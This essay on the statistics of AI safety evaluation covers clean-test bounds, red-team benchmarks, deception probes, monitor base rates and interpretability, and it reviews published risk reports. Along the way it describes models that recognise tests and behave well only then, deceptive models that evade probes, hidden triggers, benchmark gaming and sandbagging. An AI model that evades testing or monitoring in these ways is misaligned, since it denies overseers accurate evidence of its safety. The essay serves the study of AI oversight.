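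For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
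| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The limit means that a network with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 3/n. A network with a much lower rate, such as one failure in 10,000 encounters, has a 97 percent chance of getting through 300 encounters without a failure.

The same rule applies to distance. To support a claim of less than one fatal failure per 100 million kilometres, the engineers would need 300 million kilometres without a fatal failure. A fleet of 100 cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would take 30 years to drive that far, and if the engineers changed the network during that time, they would have to start again.

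If one trial fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes about 470 trials instead of 300. Engineers might instead fix the fault and run 300 new trials, repeating this until a set has no failures. If they test ten versions of the network that all still fail 1 percent of the time, each version has a 4.9 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The limit holds only if the engineers report every attempt, much as corrections for multiple testing depend on counting every test.

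### How far a clean test should change the odds

Kaur studies red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Kaur's question is how far a clean result should change the odds that the model is unsafe. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model produces harmful outputs at a rate p. Under the second, the rate is only rp, where r is a fraction such as 0.5. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by

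Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, Λ₀ is 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by about 14. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ₀ is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44 percent chance after a clean result.

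The evidence needed depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O before the test, a developer should deploy only if Λ₀ is at most 1/(L × O). Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The result must then lower the odds 100-fold, which takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 percent and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

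Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a method as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. For more common harms, Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Seven of the eight collections in the study are large enough that a model with a 1 percent harm rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result.

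Kaur finds that, at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong, measured in bits, as a result with one harmful output. Both results are evidence for a rate below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. The finding does not mean that a clean test can outweigh a known failure.

For rare harms, a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor that approaches 1/r, where r is the lower rate divided by the higher one. If the lower rate is half the higher one, that factor is only 2. But if the lower rate is zero, meaning that failures never happen, one genuine failure refutes that hypothesis. A necessary rule such as "every pedestrian is a person" is a hypothesis of this kind, and tests without failures can only lower the upper limit on how often the network breaks it.

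### Trials that are not independent

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which test cases often are not. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a camera records many frames of one street. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group correlate, a standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

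Suppose the engineers' 300 test images are 12 video clips of 25 frames each. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the images are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from 1 percent to 3.4 percent. Neighbouring frames are usually much more alike than that. If ρ is 0.9, the images are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the limit is over 20 percent. Kaur calls this correction rough and recommends statistical models that represent the dependence directly.

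Developers' reports sometimes leave out what a reader needs for such corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and found that it responded worse than a standard refusal on four. With 95 percent confidence, the share of harmful prompts on which it does so is between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

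A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts and chooses each one after reading the previous answer has run only one independent trial. To run a second, someone has to start again without using anything learned from the first.

Dependence between test results is most serious when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50 percent chance of noticing the test at the start and, if it does, behaves well throughout. Its chance of a clean result is then at least 50 percent however many prompts the testers use, so even a million clean answers can't lower the odds that the model is unsafe by more than half. Kaur argues more generally that when all the results depend on one such policy, together they can't provide more evidence than knowing the policy would.

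### Tests that discriminate better

Kaur's formula also applies to methods other than fixed lists of prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a method produces a positive result on an unsafe model, and q₀ the same probability for a safe one. A negative result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, it fails against 10 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign therefore lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1 percent of prompts and safe models to 0.05 percent. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against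 unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety.

Kaur leaves the upper limit on interpretability evidence to later work, but the same formula applies to a probe. If a deception probe flagged 95 percent of deceptive models and 1 percent of honest ones, a negative result would lower the odds that a model is deceptive by a factor of 0.99/0.05, or about 20. This seems a good reason to prefer probes to benchmarks for rare dangers.

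The 95 percent figure is hard to measure because researchers need models that they know to be deceptive, and these are scarce. Even if a probe had caught all 13 of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its miss rate would be 21 percent, since 0.79¹³ is about 0.05. To show that a probe misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 deceptive models, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss. The 21 percent limit also assumes that the 13 are a random sample of the deceptive models that someone might need to catch, and they are not. Running the same probe on the same model a second time does not lower the odds another 20-fold, because whatever made the probe miss the first time will probably make it miss again.

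### Why most alarms for rare events are false

An operator who uses a probe as an alarm also needs to know how many of its alarms will be right. This depends on the base rate, meaning how common the event is among all the cases the probe checks. Take a detector that catches 95 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the results would be:

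| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent, are correct. If 1 action in 10 were dangerous, 91 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Test sets often contain equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, and on such a set the figure would be 99 percent.

At the lower base rate, at least half of the detector's alarms would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 harmless action in 10,500. By the rule of three, the engineers would need more than 31,000 harmless test cases with no false alarms to support a rate that low. Deception probes in published tests usually have thresholds that allow a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which is more than 100 times as high.

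A rate of 10,000 false alarms per million actions may be acceptable if a second model rereads each flagged transcript for a few cents, but not if each alarm stops a car on a motorway. If a second detector with the same error rates had to confirm each alarm, and the two detectors erred independently, false alarms would fall to about 100. The pair would still catch 90 of the 100 dangerous actions, so 47 percent of the alarms would be right. But if both detectors react to the same misleading cue, such as words that sound like a denial, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

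Only about 1 in 198,000 unflagged actions is dangerous, but most of that safety comes from the low base rate. Without any detector, the figure was 1 in 10,000, so the detector improved it by a factor of about 20. The 95 percent detection rate no longer applies if someone deliberately hides dangerous actions from the detector.

### Conditions the test left out

A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between samples from the same source, but not for differences between that source and the place where the network will be used. Suppose the network fails on every snowy street, and 1 in 100,000 images in the source shows snow. A test of 3,000 images would probably include no snow and find no failures, giving an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. In a town where a fifth of the scenes are snowy, the network would fail 20 percent of the time.

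Kaur generalizes this argument. All the failures could involve inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use, so a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless we assume something about how test inputs relate to those in use. One such assumption is that no kind of scene is more than w times as common on the road as in the test. The failure rate on the road is then at most w times the rate in the test. With w = 20, a limit of 0.1 percent in the test becomes 2 percent on the road. In the snow example w is 20,000, so the same limit becomes 2,000 percent, which is above 100 percent and so rules out nothing. If the test contains no snow, no value of w satisfies the assumption.

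Engineers can test each combination of conditions separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, darkness and a dirty lens, make 1,024 combinations. To support a failure rate below 1 percent in every combination, the engineers would need about 307,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would cover only the conditions they had thought of.

Kaur compared the prompts in the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that users had sent to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only about 0.06 when compared with the users' questions. Most of these users were not trying to cause harm, so the benchmarks may be more similar to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

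A probe can fail in the same way. The probe that caught a model's false denials to business customers missed nearly all its false denials to free users. Testing it on more business customers would not have revealed this. Pressure to pass a test can also weaken the link between a signal and the concept it is meant to indicate.

### Guarantees for every input

Researchers could try to prove that no input in some range causes a failure, instead of sampling inputs. They can't check each input separately, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 20 by 20 pixels. A proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some understanding of how the network works.

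In principle, an explanation of the network could provide this. Suppose s(x) is the network's braking score for an image x, the car brakes when the score is above 0.5, and the engineers have a simpler model of the network with the score s′(x). If they can prove that

|s(x) − s′(x)| ≤ ε

for every image in the range, and that s′ is at least 0.7 whenever a pedestrian is present, then with ε = 0.1 the network's score is never below 0.6 for a pedestrian and the car always brakes. With ε = 0.3 the score could be as low as 0.4, and the proof fails.

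A small average error would not be enough. The simpler model could match the network exactly on 999 images in 1,000 and be off by 0.9 on the last one. Its average error would be 0.0009, but the car might not brake for the pedestrian in that image. The usual scores for sparse autoencoders, such as explained variance, are averages of this kind.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme that aims to limit the effect of what an explanation leaves out. The programme borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at different scales. In one version, a physicist starts with a grid of tiny magnets, replaces each block of neighbouring magnets with a single average one, and adjusts the strength of the interactions so that the coarser grid still gives the right large-scale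 measurements. As the physicist repeats these steps, some quantities grow and are called relevant, while others shrink and are called irrelevant. After ten repetitions, a detail whose influence halves each time has less than a thousandth of its original influence, while one whose influence is multiplied by 1.2 each time has about six times as much.

Greenspan and colleagues want to find similar scales in neural networks. In larger sparse autoencoders, a feature such as "scientist" splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, which they compare to the detail that a physical description gains at a finer scale. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, form the overall composition before the fine textures. The researchers aim to find the scales at which a network itself organises information, measure which features matter at each scale, and work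 out when the finer details can safely be ignored. For the last aim, they hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics".

This is still a research plan. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that modern networks meet the strict physical definition. They expect that a network may have several natural scales, or one that combines several known measures. In physics, the distance between particles provides an obvious scale, but a language model has no equally obvious one.

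The analogy with physics may also be inadequate for safety. Physicists can ignore a detail that hardly affects the measurements they care about, which are often averages over an enormous number of particles. A hidden trigger in a language model may be a tiny detail that affects almost no text, yet it may determine what the model does in the one case that matters. Any safety guarantee would have to count such a detail as relevant.

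A proof that a car will brake for every pedestrian would need an exact definition of which images show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Existing proofs are much narrower. For example, those by Mangal and colleagues involve only the last layer of an image classifier.

### Can interpretability make safeguards highly reliable?

People in AI safety often argue that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and some have called it the only one. On this view, a deceptive model could fake its answers but not its internal processes, so researchers who could read those processes would know whether to trust it.

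The argument depends on much better tools for reading a network than we have, although it is true that answers are easy to fake. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained sparse autoencoder left 15 percent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations unexplained. To show that a network contains no deceptive mechanism, someone has to rule one out in the unexplained part and show that none of the named features does more than its name suggests. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

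Finding a suspicious feature also does not prove that a model is unsafe. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but cautioned against inferring much from their existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a model needs some representation of deception to understand a detective story.

One proposal is to leave out the unexplained part. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a network, they could run only that part, and a deceptive mechanism in the rest would have no effect. But current explanations fall far short of that. In a reconstruction built from named features, the features' exact values can also carry information that their names don't describe, so the mechanism might survive in the part that researchers think they understand.

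These objections concern high reliability. They leave room for a more modest role, in which interpretability is one of several imperfect safeguards. The chance that two safeguards both miss a dangerous action is

P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

Suppose two monitors, A and B, each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If B misses half of what A misses, the figure is 5 percent, and if B misses everything A misses, it is still 10 percent. A probe may be worth adding to a monitor that reads a model's output, even if the probe is less accurate, because the two probably fail for different reasons. Researchers would have to measure how often they fail together, which requires known examples of dangerous actions.

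Future methods may change this assessment. AI systems could examine every feature of a network, which people don't have time to do, and they might discover better techniques. It is hard to say now how reliable the results would be.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers have to make safety claims in the meantime. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them.

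A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Pervasive misalignment should show up in a modest number of tests unless the model hides it, but context-dependent misalignment could be confined to conditions that no test includes.

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It bases this on four things: its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. None of these alone supports more than "unlikely", so "very unlikely" requires them to be at least partly independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If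 they do, the tests of earlier and current models could be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that expected harm is low for context-dependent misalignment it has not found.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In terms of Kaur's formula, they doubted that Anthropic's evidence would have looked very different if the models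 had been more dangerous.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made small wording changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. Real use provides far more trials than any benchmark, under the conditions that matter. But the rule of three applies only to failures that someone would have noticed, and a few weeks of ordinary work may include very few situations in which a misaligned model would have had both a reason and an opportunity to do serious harm.

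A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities avoids some of these problems because it does not require knowing what the model believes or intends. Developers can measure what a model can do on tasks with known answers, although a model that deliberately underperforms would spoil the measurement. They also have to make the argument again for each more capable model.
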